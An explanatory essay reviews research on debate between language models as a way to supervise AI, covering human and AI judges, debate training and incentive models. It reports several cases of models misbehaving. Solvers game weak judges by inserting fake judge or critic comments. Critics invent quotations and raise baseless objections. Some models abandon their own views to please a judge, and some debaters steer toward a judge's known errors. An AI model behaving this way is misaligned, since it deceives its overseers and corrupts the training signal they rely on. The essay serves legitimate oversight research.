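Khan and colleagues' QuALITY study was the first to report that debate between language models becomes more accurate as the models become more persuasive. Two models argued for different answers over three rounds. When a single consultant argued instead, each of its arguments could be twice as long as a debater's, so the judge read about the same amount either way.

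| Judge | No arguments | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

For people, replacing the consultant with a debate reduced the error rate from 22% to 12%.

The consultancy figures also show how much more convincing the true side was without an opponent. Consultants argued equally often for the right and the wrong answer, so the judge's accuracy equals 0.5 + (c_T − c_F)/2, averaged over the questions. An accuracy of 54% means that AI judges approved of the true side about 8 percentage points more often than the false one. For people, the difference was about 56 points. This supports the partial-checking reply, because a consultant that could choose its side, but couldn't tell which questions people would get wrong, would have done best by arguing for the truth.

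However, Khan and colleagues noticed that their debaters and consultants often conceded when they had to argue for a wrong answer. To reduce this, they rewrote the instructions and used more tempting wrong answers, but some of the truthful side's advantage may still come from models arguing less hard when defending falsehoods. The models had all been through RLHF, and the researchers say it is unclear whether debate would work as well with deceptive ones.

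The most important result concerns the effect of making models more persuasive. One model wrote up to 32 versions of an argument, and another, which had not seen the story, picked the version most likely to convince the judge. Nobody told either model which answer was right. The researchers used this method, and another in which models revised their arguments after criticism, to create 20 debaters of varying skill, which they ranked in a tournament.

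Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for more skilled debaters. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions. The more persuasive the debater, the more often the judge chose correctly. Selecting consultants for persuasiveness helped wrong consultants more than right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell.

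Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, so selection had more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones, perhaps by finding deceptive approaches. A more skilled opponent can counter those approaches in a debate, whereas the judge in consultancy has to see through them alone.

Another of their tests supports this explanation. Taking the majority of several verdicts from an AI judge reduced errors by 19% in debate but made consultancy very slightly worse. A majority vote removes random mistakes but not consistent ones, so the judge's mistakes in consultancy seem to have been the systematic kind that training can exploit.

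The contrast between debaters and consultants comes only from AI judges. The human judges saw arguments of one fixed strength, so the study doesn't show whether people become more accurate when debaters are more persuasive, or less accurate when consultants are. The researchers also selected among finished arguments rather than training the models to win, and such training could produce different tactics.

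### Approval without an opponent

A user who gives a chatbot a thumbs-up is in much the same position as the consultancy judge, because she has read the case for only one answer and no one has had a reason to point out what it leaves out. If Khan and colleagues' result also applies to chatbots, her approval will become a less reliable sign of truth as they become more persuasive, even if she judges as carefully as before.

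Paid raters often compare two answers, but this is only partly like a debate because neither answer responds to the other. Two answers from the same model may also contain the same mistake. If both answers to the tenant wrongly give thirty days as enough notice, the rater can only choose the better-written one. If they disagree, she can tell that something is wrong, but she still has to find the relevant clause herself.

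The researchers assigned the wrong answer to half the consultants, while a chatbot decides what to say, so the drop in accuracy with persuasive consultants doesn't show that a chatbot would choose false answers more often. Later experiments directly tested a separate question, whether the judge can tell when the chatbot has chosen a false answer.

### Before and beyond the story test

Parrish and colleagues had run two debate experiments on the same reading questions in 2022, with people writing the arguments and other people judging them. Each debater had one turn in the first experiment and two in the second. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that neither kind of debate significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

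That paper tested longer debates between skilled people, with the story hidden from the judge. Debate then did better than consultancy, but not when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Only a few months later, Khan and colleagues got their positive results with models as debaters, using a newer version of GPT-4 and selecting the best of 16 arguments.

The earliest debates probably didn't fail because they were short, since Khan and colleagues' AI judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds. What the judge can see may matter more. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal observe that debate's advantage on these questions weakens when the judge can see the passage. They suggest that some of the benefit comes from the debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from the judge getting better at verifying answers.

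Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much larger test in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. AI models judged debates on nine sets of questions, covering stories, science, mathematics, logic and images. On three sets, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On the others, everyone had the same material, but the debaters were more capable models than the judge.

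Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every set of questions. This independently confirms one of Khan and colleagues' main results, but consultancy is easy to beat because half the consultants argue for a wrong answer. A judge answering alone is a harder baseline. Debate beat that baseline when the debaters could draw on a text hidden from the judge. On the other questions, the results were mixed overall, and debate helped a little or not at all when the judge was moderately weaker than the debaters.

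Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, though by less than in Khan and colleagues' earlier study. Choosing the best of several arguments made little difference, although Khan and colleagues had used this method to create much of the variation in how persuasive their debaters were. The link between persuasiveness and truth has therefore been replicated when researchers compare weaker models with stronger ones, but it is less certain when they make the same model more persuasive by selecting its best arguments.

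### When the model chooses its side

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which a consultant chooses which answer to argue for. Of these experiments, it is the most similar to using a chatbot. The judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one.

This is a problem for approval as a training signal. If right and wrong choices earn the same approval, training on approval won't favor the right ones and will reinforce whatever the model already tends to choose. The experiment doesn't quite test Roger's hope that a well-informed model would choose the truth because it is easier to argue for convincingly. A consultant that picks a wrong answer has usually made an honest mistake, on a question where the wrong answer is tempting. The experiment compares those questions with easier ones, so it doesn't show that c_T and c_F are equal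 on any single question. It does show that a weak judge can't catch a stronger model's sincere errors from its explanation.

In open debate, a second model argues against whatever the first one chooses. The judge accepted right choices slightly less often than with a lone consultant, and wrong choices much less often. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge approves 90% of a lone consultant's choices, right or wrong, and that an opponent lowers this to 85% for right choices and 50% for wrong ones. If the model chooses correctly 80% of the time, the opponent raises the share of correct verdicts from 74% to 78%. If the model chooses correctly 95% of the time, the share falls from 86% to about 83%, because the opponent persuades the judge to reject more right choices than wrong ones.

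Even for the more reliable model, the opponent would improve the training signal, because approval of right choices would exceed approval of wrong ones by 35 points instead of zero. A person who wants an answer today might reasonably trust a very reliable model without a debate, but its developer would still need the debate to improve it.

#### Arguing against one's own beliefs

A model that argues for a wrong answer may believe it, in which case it isn't lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to separate lying from sincere error. They asked four models 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, several times in different words. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently and treated those answers as the models' beliefs.

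The models then debated the questions in front of a weaker AI judge. All four won more often when they argued for the position they believed. The researchers say this supports the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

However, the judge had its own beliefs, and chose the same side of a question in 77.7% to 85.9% of its verdicts, depending on the format, even though the debaters and their arguments changed. Language models learn from similar text and often share beliefs. A debater arguing for its own belief may therefore often have been arguing for the judge's too, which would give it an advantage whether or not insincerity weakened a debater's arguments.

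However, a comparison of the arguments themselves favored those that models made against their own beliefs. GPT-5-chat, which had not judged the debates, compared pairs of arguments in which the same model defended opposite sides of a question. It consistently rated the arguments against that model's belief as clearer and more relevant, and they tended to cite more evidence and give more examples. Carro and colleagues suggest that models may produce more elaborate arguments when they defend something they don't believe, as people sometimes do when they lie.

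Raters who grade answers for clarity and evidence could therefore reward the less sincere answer, even if a judge deciding which side was right would choose the more sincere one. But no human judged these arguments. The questions also had no agreed answers, so the results concern sincerity rather than truth.

The study also let models choose their side after reading a description of a judge who would disagree with them. They often abandoned their own view for the one the judge seemed to prefer, but rarely abandoned it when they had no description. Two of the four models switched more often when they expected an opponent, and the other two switched more often when they didn't. Expecting an opponent therefore does not reliably stop a model from siding with the judge against its own view.

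### Whether debate corrects people who start out wrong

Irving and colleagues worried about a judge who already believes a falsehood. If one debater opens with something she accepts, the other may never get her to reconsider it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a study of 507 people, provides the newest evidence on this.

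They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. In one example, a person who believes supersonic aircraft never existed has to decide whether American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market or only supported exploratory research. About half the participants in each condition began with a false general belief about their topic. Participants chose a statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had no hidden text and didn't know what the participant believed.

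| Condition | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate on the same question | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant (p = .028, corrected for the number of tests). The other changes in the table were not. The discussions that followed the last two debates changed accuracy only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.2% among people and from 54.3% to 57.1% with the two AI models.

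Averaging several people's answers worked better than conversation. Group votes, with each person's verdict weighted by their confidence, were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. In the combined debate and discussion groups, individuals were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74% of the time when they reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

These results show that debate can change mistaken minds, but the headline gain of sixteen points probably overstates how much. The published percentages imply that, of about 92 people who read a debate on the same question, 38 were right before it and 53 after. That group started roughly ten points below the others. Some of its members may have guessed badly the first time, and they would tend to do better on a second try anyway. Adding the two groups that read the same kind of debate before a discussion, about 157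 of 324 people were right before reading and 190 afterwards. That is a rise from 48% to 59%, so a gain of about ten points seems a better estimate.

The comparison with consultancy is also less certain than the two results suggest. After reading, the debate group was about 9 points more accurate than the consultancy group, which is little more than one standard error for groups of this size. Comparing the changes in each group's accuracy favours debate more strongly (a gain of 16 points against a loss of 2.5), but the debate group's low starting accuracy is a problem for this comparison too.

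Other research on people suggests the same. Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical views judge debates about COVID-19 and climate change. Carro and colleagues report that their own human judges improved more than Rahman's, but started from a lower accuracy. Khan and colleagues' human judges improved far more than either group, and they had verified quotations from a text that settled the question, whereas someone judging a claim about aviation policy has only the conflicting statements of two models.

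#### AI judges and uniform panels

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, with mixed results. Most of these judges already knew the answers, so debate could add little. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that decline was not statistically significant. Accuracy also fell for all three small open models, most sharply for Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

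To imitate mistaken people, the researchers instructed other AI judges to hold a true or false general belief. Debate often moved Claude Sonnet 4 further toward its assigned belief. In one test, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it was given true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was given false ones. Irving and colleagues had feared this failure, but not every model showed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with false beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

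Panels of AI judges also read a debate and then discussed it. When every judge on a panel was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. On panels of three, 25.8% of minority judges with the right answer abandoned it, while 17.7% of those with the wrong answer switched to the right one. On panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. On panels that mixed different models, minority judges gave up a wrong answer more often than a right one, by 27.8% to 11.1% on panels of seven.

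The evidence from the uniform panels is limited. In a test that allowed for how confident the judges on each side were, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between right and wrong minorities (p = .22). They also note that the false beliefs they inserted may have taken hold more firmly than the true ones. The judges were holding a discussion among themselves, with no quotations to check and no reward for finding mistakes, so the result is weak evidence about whether a truthful debater would win. It does suggest that adding more copies of the same AI judge won't protect against errors they share, and the larger panels were no more accurate than the small ones.

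### A critic that is better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for a way to predict when an opponent will help. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles with answers a computer can check. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a second copy of the model said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. This was a fairer test than assigning each model a side, because the second copy never had to attack an answer it thought was right.

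The judge did better with a critic than with a lone consultant for three of the five pairs of models tested. For those pairs, the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, rose by 7 to 16 points. Most of the improvement came from approving fewer wrong solutions. The rate of these approvals fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected about as many right solutions as with the consultant. These corrections are especially valuable for training, because approving a wrong solution trains the model to produce more like it.

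In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in these pairs also reacted differently to criticism, while the judges that benefited kept checking solutions themselves. With a lone consultant, one of the judges that didn't benefit checked the solution in 67–82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic present, this fell to 16–31%, because the judge summarised what the two sides had said instead of testing the solution.

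In the successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within about 3 points of the critic's, so the debate mostly passed on the critic's better judgement. Further rounds of argument after one short critique changed almost nothing. On the programming problems, a second independent consultant didn't provide the same benefit, so the judge needed disagreement and not just more explanation.

Five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were also either both present or both absent, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

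### What separates the successes from the failures

The studies differ in their questions, models and judges, so comparing them can't show which difference caused their results to differ. Experiments that changed only one feature are more informative.

Judges do better when they have evidence they can trust. When Khan and colleagues removed the verified quotations and left only the models' arguments, AI judges became less accurate in both debate and consultancy. When they removed the arguments and left only the quotations, the judges were more accurate than when they had both. In this setting, the models' own words helped the false side. Without quotations, a debater could invent a story that supported its answer, and a judge who had never seen the original couldn't tell which story was real. Either debater could accuse the other of making things up, so the accusation wouldn't help the judge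 decide.

Debate also helped most clearly when the debaters could show the judge something she didn't have. When she had all the material, as in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics and logic questions, debate helped little or not at all unless the opponent could spot errors that she missed. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters but can still follow them. They call this explanation tentative, and it fits their own human judges poorly, since debate still helped those judges even though the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the widest.

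A debater defending the true answer can still lose by arguing badly. When people in Khan and colleagues' study chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the truthful side had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. In consultancy, the most common reason was that the judge had failed to get a consultant defending the wrong answer to quote the decisive passage, which a competent opponent would have quoted.

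Finally, the judge has to check objections, not just note that the two sides disagree. Otherwise it will fall back on its prior belief, the majority or the more confident speaker. Speaking order can also matter. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 study, the AI judge strongly favoured whichever model spoke second when the debaters took turns. Most debate experiments avoid this problem by having both sides write at the same time.

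The tenant's question about leaving in June meets all these conditions if she can open the lease. A critic that has read it can point her to clause 14 and the schedule of fees, and she can check both in a minute. If she asks instead whether a court would enforce the fee, the two models may cite cases she can't assess, so she may choose the answer she hoped for.

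## Whether truth keeps its advantage when debaters are trained to win

In the experiments with AI debaters described so far, nobody had trained the models to win. The models followed instructions, or researchers picked the most persuasive of several finished arguments. Training is a harder test, because debaters can learn to exploit in every debate a weakness in the judge that they would otherwise hit only by chance.

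Suppose a model wins half its debates, but one in 200 of its arguments contains a trick, such as an invented quotation, that wins 90% of the time. Before training, the trick adds only 0.2 percentage points to the model's win rate. Under the formula from Gans's example, training raises the share of arguments that contain the trick to about 22% when λ is 0.1 and about 94% when λ is 0.05.

The formula assumes a fixed opponent, but in debate training the opponent learns too. If it learns to expose the trick, the trick stops working. But it can also learn its own tricks and use them against true answers. So the outcome depends on whether models learn to deceive the judge faster than they learn to expose deception.

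### Early attempts

Radhakrishnan (2023) trained models to debate but did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first clear improvement, after training a model to debate itself about QuALITY stories. The researchers assigned the answers, so debaters had to defend a wrong one half the time. Training could therefore improve the arguments but not the choice of answer.

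Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, evolved a model's instructions without changing the model itself. They started with 35 debating strategies in seven families, such as rationality, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, the model used the strategies in debates before a judge that couldn't see the story. The researchers then dropped the weaker half and had a language model write variations on the winners.

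In one run, strategies that won more often also led the judge to the right answer more often (correlation 0.89). But it used only ten questions, and the researchers had deliberately kept a family of incompetent strategies in the competition, which probably strengthened the correlation. In a run with 100 questions, rational strategies took the lead early, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. This could be chance, or effective deception may take longer to find than good reasoning.

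### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

The experiment closest to training a chatbot through debate comes from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model as the judge.) The model wrote a solution, then played a critic and wrote an objection to it. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and decided whether the final answer was right.

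The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Training updated the model in both roles but not the judge. The solver chose its own answers, so the experiment could show whether training made them more accurate.

The judge got about 67% of the problems right when it tried to solve them itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure this solver's progress. For comparison, they trained a second solver on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and a third directly on the correct answers.

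#### Measuring the judge's reliability

A judge that approves every solution is right 75% of the time if 75% of the solutions are correct, even though its verdicts carry no information about which ones are correct. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for how many correct and incorrect solutions the judge approves and how many of each it rejects. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct and around 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

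Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge approves 70 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The judge is correct on 85 solutions, and its coefficient is 0.58. If the solver becomes more persuasive and the judge approves 73 right solutions and 22 wrong ones, the judge is still correct on 76, but its coefficient falls to 0.19. The coefficient also falls if the judge becomes too harsh, so it can reveal a critic's tricks as well as a solver's.

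#### What happened during training

The lone solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge also became less reliable. The solver had learned to insert comments into its solutions written as if by the judge or the critic. Less than a third of the way through training, it was doing this about 90% of the time. It also declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

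With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. The critic closed about 45% of the gap to the solver trained on correct answers, which reached 77.3%.

The difference in peak accuracy is only two points. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability matters more, because a developer without the correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so needs a method that still works if training goes on too long.

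The critic may not be the only cause of this stability. To keep training stable with two players, the researchers used a learning rate four times lower and trained the solver on only half of each batch. Slower training would delay the exploitation of the judge even if the critic's objections were useless, though it less easily explains the higher peak.

Kenton and colleagues also had the judge compare two solutions and pick the better one, as paid raters often do. They expected a correct solution to make an incorrect one less convincing. In this preliminary test, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness. Showing the judge a second solution therefore does not replace having an opponent look for mistakes in the first.

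### A weaker judge and instructions to mislead

In another test, the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited it to fewer than fifty words, so that it could barely solve the problems itself. The solver without a critic quickly exploited this judge. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With both changes, the solver was almost as accurate as the one trained with a critic and the stronger judge.

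The arguments were worse than this result suggests. The critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge briefly went back to examining the mathematics. The researchers call this a tentative point in favour of longer debates.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether rewards could overcome instructions to mislead. A solver told to give a wrong final answer started with much lower accuracy than one with ordinary instructions, but training brought it to roughly the same peak, with or without a critic. They suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

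This supports the idea that truth can be the easiest route to approval, at least for a model that can already solve most of the problems. But the advantage didn't last for the lone solver with the weakened judge. The solver learned to ignore the instruction over about the first fifth of training, then began to exploit the judge. The researchers also call the test fairly mild, because a model that misbehaves on instruction may be easier to correct than one that has learned to misbehave.

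Training with rewards also overrode good instructions. A critic prompted to be honest and to confirm correct solutions often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did and behaved just like a critic prompted to attack.

### What the critics learned

The favourable results depended on a limit of 50 to 150 words on the critic's objections. In preliminary runs without a limit, the objections grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the solver's accuracy collapsed. The team expects players trained through debate to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

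With a 150-word limit, a critic may lose to a wrong solution because a subtle error can take more words than that to explain. The limit also addresses only one weakness, which the researchers happened to notice. Under the limit, the critic became more aggressive, used more bold text and sometimes dominated the debate, though the solver's accuracy remained stable.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very troubled by a dishonest critic, which they compare to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The developer keeps only the solver's first answer after training, so a critic may lie as long as its attacks improve that answer. But they admit that their critics fell short of this ideal. Alongside real mistakes, the critics pointed to supposedly catastrophic flaws and demanded that the judge reject the solution. The same network also learned both roles,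 so its habits as a critic could in principle affect its solutions.

Wells and colleagues (2026) found similarly mixed results with smaller models. Their solvers became more accurate, but their critics learned to make harsh, baseless objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. They ran each setup only once. Kenton and colleagues point out that their problems were harder and their models more capable, but they can't fully explain why debate kept their judge reliable. The model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team restricted its reasoning.

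Answers can improve while the judge gets worse because, as in open debate, the solver learns from the gap in approval between right and wrong answers. A harsh critic can widen that gap while lowering approval of both. If approval fell from 95% to 20% for right answers and from 90% to 5% for wrong ones, the gap would grow from 5 points to 15.

#### Convincing the judge of the truth

In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the solver fixed and used the correct answers to train the critic. When they rewarded the critic for correctly saying whether each solution was right, it learned to do this well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its verdict. The critic's ability to recognise correct solutions therefore did not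 make it easy to convince the judge of the truth, even though the critic was not rewarded for lying.

Deceiving the judge may also be easier to learn than mathematics. The researchers trained one solver on correct answers and another on the judge's verdicts. When they cut the number of training problems to a fifth, the first solver's performance on new problems fell much more than the second solver's reward. They think this is because a trick that fools the judge on one problem tends to work on others, while mathematical skills are more specific to the problem.

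It is also unclear how much training the critic helps. Kenton and colleagues describe a study by Gould and colleagues (2026) that approximated training by selecting the best of several outputs. Adding rounds of criticism improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. In Kenton and colleagues' own preliminary runs, however, critics that did not learn gave no advantage over a lone solver. If Gould's result also holds for full training, developers could use a fixed critic and avoid teaching it to exploit the judge.

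### Flaws that neither side can find

A critic can help with competition mathematics because it can usually point to the step that went wrong. In other arguments, both debaters can know there is a mistake without being able to find it. Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people and, in their 2020 *Debate update*, called these "obfuscated arguments".

For example, suppose the question is whether a very large number N is prime, and N is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that N is not prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but nobody knows an efficient way to find out which. A debate that covers only 20 ranges, chosen at random, will miss the false claim 98% of the time.

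In the earlier debate about counting primes, the honest debater could win by naming the half of the range with the wrong total. Here it can only insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is sound, and in both cases the judge will usually see that every step anyone examines is correct.

Barnes and Christiano accepted that the honest debater might win this debate by explaining that the quick test is much easier to verify than a search for factors. They were more worried by debates about physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string. There, a dishonest debater could support its answer with claims that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. After enough of these claims, the debater had plenty of plausible false ones to build on, and its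 argument showed no obvious sign of dishonesty.

Their explanation is that experts often know things through experience that they can't break into steps for a layperson. An expert may see that a conclusion is wrong without knowing which of thirty unfamiliar steps contains the error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw when the conclusion is wrong, either because the argument is short enough or because it would take many flaws to overturn it.

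This is a serious difficulty for the claim that truth is easiest to defend, because it applies even when the honest debater is as capable as its opponent and the judge makes no mistakes. Competition problems have fairly short solutions, so Kenton and colleagues' results are weak evidence about how often the difficulty would arise in harder work.

### Asking for probabilities instead of mistakes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing what the opponent has to do. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find a false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches a question simple enough for a person to answer.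 The prover gets a larger reward the further the estimate was from the truth, but only if the prover got the direction right.

Suppose an argument depends on ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which one. The estimator can give each claim a 90% probability while maintaining that exactly one is false and the conclusion is therefore certainly wrong. If the prover picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. The prover can therefore no longer win by using an obfuscated argument.

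Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this in general with little more computing power than the prover. However, the bound on its extra work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each step. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so each step can contain only a few claims.

#### Arguments that small doubts can overturn

A dishonest estimator could make the same estimates when all ten claims are true. The honest prover would then gain only 0.1 by challenging one of them, and less if the argument had more claims. To guarantee that honest provers win, the proposal requires stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of individual claims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion.

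The paper measures stability with a number ρ. If each claim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's probability of being wrong must be at most ρ × ε. The argument with ten necessary claims has ρ = 10, because a 10% chance of error in each claim can make the conclusion false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. Suppose 40 of 60 studies did. A critic would have to overturn at least 10 of those 40 to remove the majority, which means an average error chance of 25% per favourable study. Here ρ is only 4. To reject the conclusion, the estimator has to make much larger errors, which the prover can exploit.

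An honest prover with a stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument is broken down further. When d = 3, that minimum is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for delicate arguments, which have a larger ρ, and such a small reward might be hard to detect in real training.

The method errs on the side of rejecting arguments. False arguments lose on average whether or not they are stable, but some true ones lose too. Many mathematical proofs would be at risk of losing, since one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof.

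The definition of stability has already needed a correction. The main theorem in the paper's 2025 version contained an error, which three additional authors found and fixed for the July 2026 version.

#### From the theorem to training

The theorem also assumes that an honest prover can answer every smaller claim it makes, and that the person who settles the last question gets it right. The theorem describes the best strategies, but a developer would still need evidence that training finds them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, point out that a model might avoid trying certain strong counterarguments, so training would never reward them. They suggest ways to detect this but say nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

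In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe their study as the first full test of this kind of debate with trained language models. They used questions about long texts, where they could check the answers, and designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions. Even so, they present the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

### Judges who make predictable mistakes

The assumption that the judge gets the last question right is especially important because debaters influence which question that is. Suppose a debate could end on any of 1,000 simple questions, and the judge would get 10 of them wrong. If the final question were random, the judge would be wrong 1% of the time. But a debater that has learned which 10 questions the judge gets wrong can steer towards one of them, so a judge that is 99% accurate on the questions could still decide most debates incorrectly.

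According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show theoretically that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and suggest diverse juries as a possible remedy, since a trick that works on one judge may fail on others. Kenton and colleagues averaged several verdicts from one judge, which does not offer this protection.

Human judges have such weaknesses too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests whether rhetoric aimed at known human biases gives one side an advantage in debates with known correct answers. The researchers first screened the debates with an AI judge and kept only those in which the rhetoric shifted its verdict in the intended direction. The selected debates therefore can't show how often ordinary debaters would mislead people. But training also selects for whatever shifts the judge's verdict, so these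 debates may be a better guide to what trained debaters would do.

Carro and colleagues' experiments with panels give some support to the idea of a diverse jury. After reading a debate, panels of seven judges drawn from five different AI models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they discussed it. Panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though the fall was not statistically significant. But the debaters had not trained against these panels, so they had no chance to learn which weaknesses the different models shared.

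## Whether errors surface in time to change the reward

The judges in these experiments gave their verdicts as soon as they had read the arguments. Outside experiments, people act on the answers they get. A tenant who believes that thirty days' notice is enough will give notice, move out in June and receive a bill for the fee. She learns that the answer was wrong without reading the lease, because the landlord enforces it. She may then mark the answer down, complain, or take her next question to another company's chatbot.

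One argument is that users discover errors often enough for accuracy to win more approval over time. A false answer may please a user at first, but a chatbot answers similar questions millions of times, and some of those users find out. Companies earn money from returning users, so they have good reason to look for complaints and train the model to stop making the error. On this view, an experiment that collects approval immediately measures it when false answers do best.

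### From a mistake to a lower reward

A false answer loses reward in this way only if the error becomes apparent within the period the developer measures. Someone must then trace the error to the answer, and the discovery must change how the developer trains or selects the model.

Suppose a false answer gains 0.1 in immediate approval over the true one, and would lose 0.5 if someone traced the error to it. Half of such errors show themselves, 30% of those do so in time, and users trace half of those to the answer. If every traced error changes the reward, the expected cost is

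0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0375

This expected penalty is well below 0.1, so the false answer earns more reward on average. If every error that surfaced did so in time and users always traced it, the expected penalty would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the truthful answer would earn more.

With these values, truthful answers are the better strategy only if more than 20% of errors end up changing the reward. If the four links between answer and reward were equally reliable, each would have to hold about 67% of the time. If each held 60% of the time, only 13% of errors would change the reward.

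Timing limits the expected penalty most in this example. A developer who waited long enough to catch every error that eventually surfaces would raise the penalty to 0.125, just enough to favour truthful answers. Perfect tracing without the wait would raise it only to 0.075. But waiting doesn't help if the discovery never reaches the training data. If only one user in five goes back to change her rating, even the favourable figure of 0.25 falls to 0.05.

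An average can also hide differences between questions. Suppose 40% of errors surface in time to change the reward on half of a chatbot's questions, and none do on the other half. The average is 20%. If that is high enough to cancel the gain from lying, a model that couldn't tell the questions apart would gain nothing by lying, but a model that could would do best to answer the first half truthfully and the second half with whatever pleased the user.

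### Mistakes that nobody discovers

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets where buyers know less than sellers. An early classification by Phillip Nelson had two categories. Buyers can inspect *search goods*, such as clothes, before they pay, and they learn the quality of *experience goods*, such as wine, by using them. Darby and Karni (1973) added a third category in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introducing the term *credence goods* for goods and services whose quality the buyer may never learn (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*).

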